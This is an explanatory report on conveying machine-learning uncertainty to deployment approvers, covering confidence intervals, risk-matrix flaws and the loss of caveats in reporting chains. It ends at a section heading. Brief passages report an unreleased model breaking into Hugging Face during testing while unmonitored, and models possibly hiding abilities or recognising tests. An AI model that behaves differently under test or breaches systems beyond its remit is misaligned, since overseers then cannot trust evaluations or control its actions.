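# Communicating machine learning uncertainty to non-technical executives who approve deployment

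## What the approver decides and what can be uncertain about a learned system

A learned system is software that a machine learning procedure has adjusted until its outputs fit a large set of past examples, without anyone writing out the rules it follows. Banks use such systems to score loans, hospitals use them to sort patients, and AI developers sell general-purpose ones to the public. Before a system goes into use, an approver has to allow it. The approver may be an executive, a committee or a board, and often has no training in statistics or software. The decision then rests on an approval paper, a document or set of slides in which technical staff summarise their findings.

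Any summary leaves things out, and it is hard to keep in view both how large the risks are and how sure anyone is about them. Doing so depends on arithmetic, on how people read numbers and words, on what staff are willing to report upwards, and on rules about what a paper must contain. The relevant research therefore comes from statistics, psychology, organisation studies and regulation.

### From the tester to the board

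In a large organisation, several people usually handle the evidence. Testers run the system on cases with known answers and record where it fails. Their team lead turns the record into a report. A risk function (a department that checks other departments' work) reviews the report and may ask for more tests. An executive then decides whether to approve deployment, and a board oversees the executive. Titles vary, and in small firms one person may do several of these jobs.

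Some AI developers have published their own versions of this chain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff compile test results into a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges how dangerous the model's abilities are and whether the safeguards suffice, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, decides whether to proceed and may accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them.

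Such arrangements change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out a similar process. Subject experts draft a risk report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" receive the report with this internal criticism and make the final decision. The board and a separate oversight trust receive both after the decision. The board and trust must explicitly approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already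 pose much of the risk. The July 2026 version was the latest that Anthropic listed on 2 December 2026.

Bank regulators put more emphasis on who checks a model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US agencies in April 2026, distinguishes the people who develop a model, those who validate it, and the internal auditors who judge whether the whole arrangement works. It calls for "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to change a decision. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, the newest systems a bank might want to use.

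Besides approving or rejecting a model, an approver can approve it with conditions or delay its release. When a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve describes restricting its use or monitoring its performance more closely, and telling the people affected about its limitations. OpenAI judged that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and it tied the release to stronger safeguards (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

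Which option makes sense depends on what is uncertain. Delaying deployment helps if more testing would answer the question. Limiting deployment to certain cases helps if the system works well on those cases and its performance on the others is unknown. The approver can't tell these situations apart from a single score.

### A triage model that is "96% accurate"

In an invented example, a hospital group is considering a model that sorts incoming patients by urgency, and it expects to use the model 200,000 times a year. Testers run the model on 1,000 past cases for which doctors have settled the right answer. The model errs on 40 of them, including 5 of the 50 cases that involve a rare type of patient. None of the errors is a severe failure, which the hospital defines as sending home someone with a life-threatening condition. The headline of the approval paper is "96% accurate".

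| What the testers counted | Observed rate | 95% range for the true rate | What that means in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 errors in 1,000 cases | 4% | about 2.9% to 5.4% | 8,000 errors (5,800 to 10,800) |
| 5 errors in 50 cases of the rare type | 10% | about 4% to 21% | 1,000 errors (400 to 2,100), if the type stays at 5% of patients |
| 0 severe failures in 1,000 cases | 0% | up to about 0.3% | up to about 600 severe failures |

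The ranges reflect sampling error, the gap between the measured rate and the true rate that arises because the testers tried only some cases. Another 1,000 patients might have produced 33 errors, or 46. A 95% confidence interval is computed so that, over many repeated tests, 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. This does not quite mean that the range on the slide has a 95% chance of containing the true rate. That interpretation applies to a Bayesian credible interval, which requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. People commonly confuse the two, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025).

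The method of calculation matters when the numbers are small. The textbook interval takes the observed rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases. For 5 errors in 50 this gives 1.7% to 18.3%. The Wilson interval corrects for the small sample, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the same 5 errors, the centre moves up to 12.9% and the margin is 8.5 points, which gives the 4% to 21% in the table. The textbook method would have understated the upper end, which is the part an approver ought to worry about. Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on 80,000 simulated sets of results with between 3 and 100 cases each. At 100 cases, the textbook intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, while the Wilson interval performed well. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the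 Results* (September 2026) ranked the Wilson interval and the closely related Jeffreys interval best on simulated right-or-wrong data.

Many published scores come without an uncertainty interval. *evalci* (2026) criticises treating a test score as an exact measurement. In its re-analysis of one public ranking of models, a third of the score differences between adjacent models were not statistically significant. An executive who picks a supplier because its model ranks one place higher may be relying on a difference due to chance.

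The rare type needs its own interval, because results from one group of cases are weak evidence about another. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about large benchmarks that combine many smaller tasks. Fifty cases are too few to tell whether the triage model's error rate on the rare type is about the same as the overall 4% or five times as high, and an approver told only that the model is "96% accurate" would not know about this uncertainty.

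Accuracy also doesn't show which errors a model makes. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2024) describes a heart disease prediction model that was right on 92% of 456 test records. Missing a person at risk does more harm than alarming a healthy one, but both errors lower accuracy by the same amount. Suppose a triage model makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, 100 of which are urgent, and 20 of those errors are urgent patients told to wait. The model would miss a fifth of urgent patients and still be 96% accurate. A model that marked every patient as non-urgent would be 90% accurate on the same cases.

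The miss rate is also less certain than the headline figure because it is based on 100 cases rather than 1,000. For 20 misses in 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 13% to 29%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the same effect with 2,000 texts, of which only 300 are used to calculate the share of true cases the model catches.

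The textbook formula for the confidence interval fails when a test finds zero severe failures, the result most likely to reassure. The interval then has zero width, as if the test had proved that severe failures never happen. A better approach is to find the highest true failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean test. If each use fails severely with probability p, the chance of no severe failures in 1,000 independent cases is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 0.003, or 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives about the same answer. At 200,000 uses a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 600 severe failures.

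That figure is a ceiling, and the true rate may be far lower. But a clean test does little to rule out rates well under the ceiling. If the true rate were 0.1%, or 200 severe failures a year, the model would still pass 1,000 cases without one about 37% of the time. To bring the ceiling down to 20 a year, the testers would need 30,000 cases without a severe failure. Delaying deployment for more testing is a realistic way to measure the average error rate more precisely. For rare and severe failures, that testing may take longer than the hospital can wait, and a limit on the model's use, such as a nurse's check before anyone goes home, may do more good.

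### What the intervals do not cover

All of these ranges hold only if future patients resemble the tested ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it handles in use. On patients outside the rare type, the triage model made 35 errors in 950 cases, or 3.7%. If the hospital opens a new clinic and the rare type grows from 5% to 30% of patients, the expected error rate rises to about 5.6%, or about 11,200 errors a year. This is above the original interval, even though the model has not changed and the testers made no mistake.

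Training data can also go out of date. Sivaprasad and Reiter examine a public tool that estimates the chance of having a baby after fertility treatment. Its makers built it on British data from 1999 to 2008, and treatment has advanced since then. Other researchers have checked the underlying model on more recent patients elsewhere, which helps. But the data lacked body mass index and smoking, both of which affect fertility, and patients who gave feedback kept asking whether the prediction applied to someone with their history. The Federal Reserve's approach to such shifts is to monitor after launch for changes in products, clients and market conditions. An approver can also restrict a system, at least at first, to the kind of case on which it was tested.

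Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose the hospital lets the triage model act alone whenever it gives its answer a probability of 98% or more, and sends all other patients to a nurse. The approver would expect no more than about 2 in 100 of the automatic decisions to be wrong. If those answers are right only 95% of the time, 5 in 100 will be wrong, and the safeguard is much weaker than the approver believed. Two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration, so the approver can't judge calibration from the headline accuracy figure. Sivaprasad and Reiter point to one way of showing it, a chart that plots the model's stated confidence against how often it was right.

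Some failures are missing from the count because nobody looked for them. The triage testers may have used only typed notes, while half the clinics dictate theirs. The list of possible failures for a general-purpose AI model has no clear end. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that they might recognise tests more often than it believes. Adding more test cases does not solve the problem if a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

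Estimates also differ in the strength of their evidence, meaning how much support they have and how good that support is, regardless of the size of the estimate. An error rate of 4% could come from 1,000 recent patients at the same hospital or from a supplier's brochure. Strength can also vary within one model. The heart disease model that Sivaprasad and Reiter describe labels some people low risk based on 1,519 past patients and others based on 19, and both groups would see the same 92% accuracy.

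The answers used to test the model can also be uncertain. Two experienced doctors may disagree about how urgent a patient is, and the 4% then depends partly on whose view the testers adopted. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) argues that some professional uncertainty comes from legitimate differences of interpretation, and that no percentage can express it. The paper offers no experimental evidence that approvers or anyone else would decide better without the percentage. For a triage model, the practical course is probably to report both the rate and how often the doctors disagreed.

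### Ordinary software and familiar hazards

A learned system can fail in ways that executives who have approved conventional software may not expect. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer can read them. If a rule marks every patient with a temperature above 40°C as urgent, the reviewer knows what will happen to all such patients, including those who never appeared in a test. A learned system has no such rule to read, so its makers know its behaviour mainly from trying it out. Repairs are also harder to limit to one fault, because retraining the system on new data may make it fail on cases it used to get right. The old test results then become less reliable.

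Learned systems and conventional software differ in degree here, since large conventional programs also fail in ways nobody foresaw. Still, the Federal Reserve makes a similar distinction. Its definition of a model excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

Hazards with long accident records also differ from new learned systems in how much evidence supports a risk estimate. An insurer who prices car crashes can start from decades of claims, so an estimate such as "one in 10,000" is based on many counted events. A new learned system has only its test results and perhaps a short trial. For the triage model, the only evidence about severe failures is a set of 1,000 cases in which none occurred. OpenAI acknowledges the same gap in a footnote, noting that past deployments are informative about existing risks, but that for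 new risks a developer may need safeguards against harms that have never happened. The hospital would learn far more from a year of use than it did from the test, but patients would be exposed to any failures during that year, and some of the evidence would no longer apply to a new version of the model.

### Five points of failure

Between the test and the decision, things can go wrong in five places.

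1. Nobody measures the risk. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Monitoring was not running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according to the chief scientist's account, which Constantin reported.
2. Someone measures the risk but does not pass it on. The triage testers know about the 5 errors in 50, and their team lead drops the figure because 50 cases seem too few to bother the board with.
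3. The result goes up in a form that drops what matters. "96% accurate" does this. So can a coloured cell in a risk matrix, a grid that turns a likelihood category and a severity category into one rating.
4. The approver receives the result and misreads it, for instance by taking "no severe failures in 1,000 cases" to mean that severe failures do not happen. Among 37 patients who gave feedback on the fertility tool, 24% said they did not understand what their results meant, as Sivaprasad and Reiter found. A reader who misunderstands without noticing would not show up in such a figure.
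5. The approver understands the risk and overrules it.

Only the first four are failures of information. In the fifth case, the approver understood the risk from the paper and weighed it against something else. That may be the right decision. If the hospital's nurses now misjudge 8% of patients, a model that errs on 4% could save lives even if its figure for the rare type is worrying. The approver may also be giving in to pressure to meet a launch date. Either way, a clearer interval or a better safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) would not have changed what the approver knew.

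The distinction matters for the remedy, because redesigning the slides won't change what an organisation launches if the real problem is commercial pressure. Outsiders also find the distinction hard to draw, because after an accident, executives who overruled a warning have a strong motive to say they never received it, and staff who softened one have a strong motive to say it was clear.

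## Mathematical analysis of risk matrices

A risk matrix has bands of likelihood along one axis and bands of severity along the other. Each axis typically has three to eight bands, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. Whoever designs the matrix gives each cell a rating, usually a colour. Staff then estimate the likelihood and severity of a possible accident and read off the colour of the cell where the two bands meet. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) explains that in the petroleum industry green means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means unacceptable without mitigation.

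The Ministry recommends the matrix for roughly sorting many issues early in a project. Later, the rating may determine how senior a manager must be to review and accept each risk, so that senior managers are not swamped with minor ones. A wrong colour can therefore keep a risk from reaching the approver.

Checking a risk matrix requires a measure of risk to compare its colours with. The usual measure is expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. For example, a 10% chance of losing $2 million has an expected loss of $200,000. Cox (2008) worked out how well any grid of colours can agree with that measure in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

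### The colours that Cox's conditions allow

Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. All the combinations with a risk of 0.2 then lie on a downward-sloping curve, which includes severity 1 with likelihood 0.2 and severity 0.5 with likelihood 0.4. The edges of the matrix's cells are vertical or horizontal, so they can't follow this curve. The results below all come from this mismatch. The steps follow Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post that goes through the proof.

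Cox's first condition, weak consistency, requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. It does not constrain the colours in between.

If every point in a red cell must have a higher risk than every point in a green cell, then a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose a 3 × 3 grid has a green cell in the centre and a red cell to its right, and risk is severity times likelihood. A severity of 0.66 and a likelihood of 0.65 give a risk of 0.43 in the green cell, while a severity of 0.67 and a likelihood of 0.34 give a risk of 0.23 in the red cell. The same reversal occurs at any shared edge, because a curve of equal risk crosses the edge, with some green points above the curve and some red points below it.

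The bottom row and the left column also cannot contain a red cell. The bottom row includes likelihoods close to zero, so it includes risks close to zero however severe the harm. For example, the worst possible harm with a likelihood of 0.01 has a risk of 0.01, while the green cell in the bottom left corner contains risks of up to 0.11. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

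The next condition, betweenness, concerns small changes. If the rating goes from green to red as likelihood and severity both rise, it should pass through another colour on the way. No 2 × 2 grid can meet this condition.

The last condition, consistent colouring, would ideally give equal risks equal colours. No grid can do this, because curves of equal risk never run along the cell edges, so Cox applies the idea only to the extreme colours, red and green. A cell must be red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in a green cell. The corresponding rule holds for green, and all other cells get an intermediate colour.

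Only one way of colouring a 3 × 3 grid in three colours satisfies all three conditions. The table shows it, with the lowest and highest risk in each cell.

| | Severity 0 to ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood ⅔ to 1** | green (0 to 0.33) | yellow (0.22 to 0.67) | red (0.44 to 1) |
| **Likelihood ⅓ to ⅔** | green (0 to 0.22) | yellow (0.11 to 0.44) | yellow (0.22 to 0.67) |
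| **Likelihood 0 to ⅓** | green (0 to 0.11) | green (0 to 0.22) | green (0 to 0.33) |

A 4 × 4 grid in three colours also has only one solution, in which the left column and bottom row are green, the four cells in the top right corner are red, and the rest are yellow. A 5 × 5 grid has two solutions.

Many executives would find the permitted 3 × 3 grid odd because a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green. Coloring the bottom right cell red instead would break weak consistency, because that cell also contains the worst outcome at a likelihood of one in a million.

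### Poor resolution, range compression and ranking reversal

Even the permitted grid can't rank most pairs of risks. The green and yellow risk ranges overlap, as do the yellow and red, so a reader can rank two risks with certainty from their colours only if one is green and the other is red. If risks were spread evenly over the 3 × 3 grid, such pairs would make up 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or about 12%, of the total. On the 4 × 4 grid, they would make up 22%. Cox puts the share of pairs that typical matrices can compare correctly and unambiguously at less than 10%. The exact figure depends on the grid and on how the risks are spread.

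Range compression, which means giving the same rating to risks of very different sizes, is worst where a band has no upper limit. One drilling matrix had a top band for losses above $20 million. A loss just above $20 million would get the same rating as a $50 billion loss, roughly what the Macondo oil spill cost BP.

Ranking reversal means that the smaller of two risks gets the higher rating. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example of Cox's based on a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both are arguably frequent enough for the top likelihood band. The first leak counts as negligible in severity and gets a medium rating, while the second gets a high rating. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

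### When the severe harms are the rare ones

Cox's harshest finding concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as severity rises. A 2 × 2 grid with both axes divided at 0.5 shows the problem. The grid rates a risk low if it is below 0.5 on both axes, high if it is above 0.5 on both, and medium otherwise. Suppose that likelihood = 0.75 − severity for every hazard on the list.

A hazard with severity 0.375 and likelihood 0.375 has a risk of 0.14 and a low rating. A hazard with severity 0.6 and likelihood 0.15 has a medium rating, although its risk is 0.09, about a third smaller.

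The matrix makes the same mistake with every pair of a low and a medium hazard on this line. Risk along the line is severity × (0.75 − severity), which peaks at severity 0.375. Hazards rated low have severities between 0.25 and 0.5, and their risks are all above 0.125. Hazards rated medium all have risks below 0.125. An executive who used the ratings to pick the more serious hazard in such a pair would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time, so the matrix is worse than random choice on these pairs. The same holds if 0.75 is replaced by any other number between 0.5 and 1. Above 1 the problem disappears, because no hazard falls in the low cell.

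Likelihood and severity are probably negatively correlated for many learned systems, since a system that often made severe errors would seldom reach an approver. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, give the similar reason that managers have already worked to make severe hazards of all kinds rare. They tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada, for which likelihood and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81).

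The matrix did fairly well on the observed figures. Epstein-Barr virus, with a calculated risk of 90, was yellow, and TT virus, with a risk of 3, was green. Range compression was clear, since green covered risks from 0.003 to 3. But too few infections fell in the higher colours for a full test, so Vatanpour and colleagues fitted a curve to the data and generated four more points from it. Two of these were yellow with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, well below the risk of 3 for TT virus, which was green. Cox's problem can therefore arise with realistic numbers, though Vatanpour and colleagues judged that its practical scope was limited in this case. The severity values, from 10 to 100,000, were largely a matter of judgement, and other values would have changed the calculated risks.

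### Scores made from ranks

Many organisations number the likelihood and severity bands and multiply the numbers to get a score. Krisper objects that the numbers are only ranks. An ordinal scale, such as places in a race, gives the order of items but not the distances between them, so multiplying a 4 for "likely" by a 5 for "severe" has no defined meaning. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, points to what looks like the same mistake in a sample matrix from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority.

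Krisper compares two oil leaks by multiplying their scores for quantity and frequency. A car that leaks half a litre a week gets 2 for quantity and 3 for frequency, so it scores 6. A plane that leaks 100 litres every six months gets 4 and 1, so it scores 4. The car ranks higher even though it leaks only 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. (Krisper gives about 100 litres a year for the car, which doesn't fit half a litre a week.) An assessor who rounded "every six months" up to "monthly" would have given the plane an 8 and ranked it above the car.

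Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, looked at how such scores work in petroleum engineering. In a database of industry papers, they found 527 that mentioned risk matrices and excluded those from before 2000. They kept the papers that recommended a matrix as best practice and showed one in use, which left 30 after they removed repeated examples. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of them, a yellow cell could hold a larger expected loss than the red cells.

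Their main example is a drilling hazard with three possible outcomes. In 25 of the papers, a higher number meant a worse risk. In the other five, 1 was the worst. The choice looks harmless, but it changes the order:

| Outcome | Likelihood | Cost, mid-range | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3m | $1.2m | 5 × 4 = 20 (ranks 1st) | 2 × 3 = 6 (ranks 2nd) |
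| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5m | $1.25m | 3 × 5 = 15 (ranks 2nd) | 4 × 2 = 8 (ranks 3rd) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50m | $2.5m | 2 × 6 = 12 (ranks 3rd) | 5 × 1 = 5 (ranks 1st) |

With the more common direction, the scores put the blowout last, although it has twice the expected loss of either of the others.

The ranking also depends on where the designer sets the limits of the bands, even when the facts about the well stay the same. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest likelihood band at 1% or less and made each later limit a fixed multiple of the one before. With a multiplier of 2.15, the limits are 1%, 2.15%, 4.6%, 9.9% and 21.4%. Loss of well control, at 10%, falls just above the fourth limit, so it scores 25 and ranks first, ahead of the other two at 24. At a multiplier of 2.20, the fourth limit rises to 10.6%, and loss of well control drops to 20 and ranks last. At 2.25, the blowout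 also moves down a band and scores 18, so loss of well control ranks second. In one of their tests, where 6 was the worst score, moving the limits on the cost axis did not change the order.

They also measured visual distortion using a "lie factor" adapted from work on misleading charts, which is the relative change in the real quantity divided by the relative change in the score. In the drilling matrix, moving from the third cost band to the fourth raises the mid-range cost from $625,000 to $3 million, an increase of 380%, while the score rises from 3 to 4, or 33%, giving a lie factor of 11.4. The highest average they report across nine papers is 5,935, for one paper's likelihood axis.

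The lie factor is the weakest part of Thomas and colleagues' case. Any scale on which each band is ten times the last has a large lie factor, including scales that engineers read without trouble. Thomas and colleagues accept that such data are hard to draw in proportion, but answer that a logarithmic chart applies the same scale to all values, whereas a matrix distorts some parts of the data more than others.

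The scores that people choose may compress the range further. In six papers with enough data to check, 83% of the likelihood scores fell between the ends of the scale, which Thomas and colleagues attribute to a reluctance to pick extremes. Talbot (2023) offers a simpler explanation in *Yet another article about risk matrices*. He argues that organisations have already dealt with risks that are both likely and disastrous, and don't record the trivial ones. The data can't show which explanation is right. An even spread across a five-point scale would put 60% of scores in the middle three places, and only 52% of the severity scores were there.

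### The triage model in a grid

The hospital's triage model shows what a matrix does to sampling error. The table below uses the six likelihood bands from the drilling matrix.

| Test result | 95% range | Likelihood bands that the range touches |
|---|---|---|
| 4% errors overall | 2.9% to 5.4% | two (1–5% and 5–10%) |
| 10% errors on the rare type of patient | 4% to 21% | four (from 1–5% up to 20–40%) |
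| No severe failures | up to 0.3% | one (1% or less) |

For the rare type, staff have to choose one of four bands, and their choice may determine the colour. The measured rate of 10% is exactly on the limit of a band, so one more error in the test would have moved it into another band.

Severe failures matter most to the hospital, but they look like the most settled of the three results because their whole range fits inside one band. That band would allow 2,000 severe failures a year, over three times the upper limit from the test. Under weak consistency, the cell also can't be red because it is in the bottom row.

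When bands are narrower, the uncertainty can span several of them, which one coloured cell can't show. Vatanpour and colleagues used likelihood bands that each covered a factor of ten. On their scale, a clean test of 1,000 cases is compatible with every band from "medium", which contains the 0.3% ceiling, through "low" and "very low" to "extremely low", and with rates below the scale. Krisper notes that an assessor has no way to record an estimate that spans several classes, or one much narrower than a class.

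A risk matrix has no axis for the strength of the evidence, so an error rate of 4% goes in the same cell however well or badly it is supported. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests drawing error bars on the matrix, which would help with sampling error but not with distribution shift or with failures that nobody tested for. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, proposes showing confidence in a rating by the size of its symbol. Both additions are sensible, but they imply that the colour alone is not enough, and they are lost when someone copies only the colour into a summary.

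For systems that depend heavily on software, the likelihood estimate may rest on little evidence. Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), describes the official risk assessment of a Black Hawk helicopter upgrade. It rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, citing duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. Duplicate hardware protects against parts wearing out, which doesn't happen to software. Leveson argues that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, which careful coding does not fix. Her own method of hazard analysis revealed realistic ways for the "improbable" failures to happen. She calls this evidence anecdotal, and she developed the method herself, but likelihood is equally hard to estimate for a learned system with a short record.

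Users of a matrix also rate each risk separately, which allows what the Ministry calls accident splitting. Suppose the triage team estimated the likelihood of severe failures at the 0.3% ceiling, then listed four life-threatening conditions separately at 0.075% each. In Vatanpour and colleagues' bands, one "medium" likelihood would become four "low" ones, although the same number of patients would be sent home. The team could do this without intending to lower the rating, since Talbot recommends listing the different outcomes of one accident separately to make them easier to rate. But the Ministry also warns that experts who know the grid may lean towards estimates that attract less scrutiny.

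### How the defences hold up

Talbot, a risk consultant, argues that a matrix only has to sort risks into groups that need more or less attention, and that it hardly matters whether a risk is third or fourth on the list. Cox's proofs partly support this. In a grid that meets weak consistency, and with sound estimates, no red risk is smaller than a green one, so it is reasonable to start with the red cells. But green cells in the permitted 3 × 3 grid contain risks of up to 0.33, larger than many yellow ones, so sending only yellow and red items to the approver would leave out some of the larger risks. And since all 30 petroleum papers broke at least one of Cox's rules, an approver can't assume that a company's grid meets even weak consistency.

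Talbot also replies that no tool can correctly rank more than a small share of randomly chosen pairs. That is wrong if good estimates exist, because multiplying likelihood by severity then ranks every pair. It is partly right if the estimates are poor, because when the intervals for two risks overlap widely, nobody knows which risk is larger, and the matrix has lost less information than Cox's figures imply. An approver would still want to know that the estimates are poor.

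Talbot's and Cox's views on spending are closer than they seem. Cox argues that managers can't use ratings to decide where to spend money, and Talbot agrees that ratings aren't meant for that. In one of Talbot's examples, a leaking pipe in an office kitchen rates as a low risk, but the office should still call a plumber because it costs so little. A colour doesn't show the cost of a remedy, which an approver also needs to know when choosing between delay, restrictions and a nurse's check.

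Logarithmic scales are a better defence. If each band covers a factor of ten, a band's number is roughly the logarithm of the quantity, so adding two such numbers amounts to multiplying the quantities. Krisper's complaint about arithmetic on ranks is then much weaker. The Ministry reproduces an example from shipping guidelines that works this way.

The only remaining error comes from rounding, and its size is known. Risks within one cell can differ by a factor of 100, as the Ministry points out. When two scores differ by one, the risk with the lower score can be up to ten times larger. When they differ by two or more, the order is right. Grids with evenly spaced bands don't offer this guarantee, and it doesn't hold for bands with no outer limit, such as "over $20 million". A logarithmic axis also never reaches zero, so Cox's ban on red cells in the bottom row doesn't apply unless the designer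 adds a band that includes zero, such as "less than 1 in 100,000".

Careful design can remove some of the worst results. Talbot objects, with some merit, that Cox's example uses a 2 × 2 grid, which organisations rarely use. In the permitted 3 × 3 grid, hazards with likelihood = 0.75 − severity are yellow if their severity is between 0.33 and 0.42, and green otherwise. The yellow hazards are the largest risks, as they should be. But the 3 × 3 grid can still rate a smaller risk above a larger one. A hazard with severity 0.35 and likelihood 0.35 is yellow with a risk of 0.12, while one with severity 1 and likelihood 0.33 is green with a risk of 0.33.

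*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), by two staff members at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, proposes a more thorough redesign. An ordinary weather matrix treats moderate, severe and extreme as separate categories and gives no warning for a likelihood below 10%. A forecast that gives each category a 9% chance therefore produces no warning, although the chance of at least moderate weather is 27%. But a forecast with an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse produces a yellow warning.

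Taggart and Wilke nest the severity categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". Forecasters mark one cell in each column, and the highest colour among those cells sets the warning. The left column and the bottom row always get the lowest rating, as in Cox's solution, but here the purpose is to avoid a permanent state of warning. Under this scheme, more likely or more severe weather can never lower the warning.

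For the triage model, the columns could be any error, an error that causes harm, and an error that causes death. The hospital would have to estimate a probability for each, and the approver could simply see those numbers. The design also does not show how well supported each probability is. It does not refute Cox's proofs, because it guarantees only a sensible order of warnings, not that the colours correspond to expected loss.

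Risk matrices can still be defended on the grounds that they get people talking, which the proofs do not refute. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep the matrix for this reason, provided that users treat the results with scepticism, and Talbot thinks the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. However, discussion may not lead to agreement. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) asked people to rate hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute the differences to beliefs and worldviews that the assessors seldom stated. Talbot says that independent teams reach similar ratings when the risk and each band are precisely defined, but offers no data. Any benefit from the discussion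 goes to those who take part, and an approver who was absent receives only a colour, with no record of the disagreement behind it.

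## Theories of why reports lose detail on the way up

A risk matrix discards detail by design, but reports also lose detail when staff can write whatever they like. Organisation theorists attribute this to the effort people save by passing on only their conclusions. Economists point out that people with a stake in a decision may have reason to be vague about the facts.

### Passing on the conclusion without the evidence

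In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) described uncertainty absorption, in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. At the hospital with the triage model, a tester might record 5 errors among 50 patients of the rare type and add that 50 cases are few. The team lead then writes that the model is "somewhat weaker on rare presentations". The risk team, which has a dozen other models to review, writes that performance is "acceptable across patient groups". Each statement is an honest and defensible summary of the one before.

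Summaries like these save a lot of effort. The approver can't read 1,000 case records for every model, and the testers understand the records better. If the hospital's executives rechecked everything, they would need as much time and training as its testers.

An approver who receives only the conclusion cannot check the inference behind it. "Acceptable across patient groups" could follow from 5 errors in 50 cases, from 50 in 500, or from a test that included no patients of a rare type. The approver can only decide how far to trust the person who wrote it. That person has in effect made part of the decision, perhaps without knowing how much risk the approver would accept.

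Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2019) report in *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* that the book had more than 29,000 citations by August 2019, and that critics find it too general and some of its propositions obvious. Both criticisms could apply to the concept of uncertainty absorption. It can seem obvious because it is hard to doubt that uncertainty absorption happens, and too general because it doesn't specify the rate at which doubts disappear.

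A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly reports could lose detail on the way up. Suppose a caveat passes through four layers of staff, and each layer independently keeps it with probability 0.7. The caveat then has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of reaching the approver. If each layer kept it with probability 0.9, the chance would be 66%. For the caveat to reach the approver 90% of the time, each layer would have to keep it more than 97% of the time.

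Independence is the doubtful assumption here, because some caveats are easier to cut than others. Suppose half of the caveats each have a 95% chance of being kept at every layer, and the other half each have a 45% chance. The first layer still keeps 70% on average, but 43% now reach the approver instead of 24%. The caveats that get through are mostly those that looked important to everyone, so a warning that only a specialist would recognise as serious is much less likely than average to reach the approver.

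### When the sender wants a different decision

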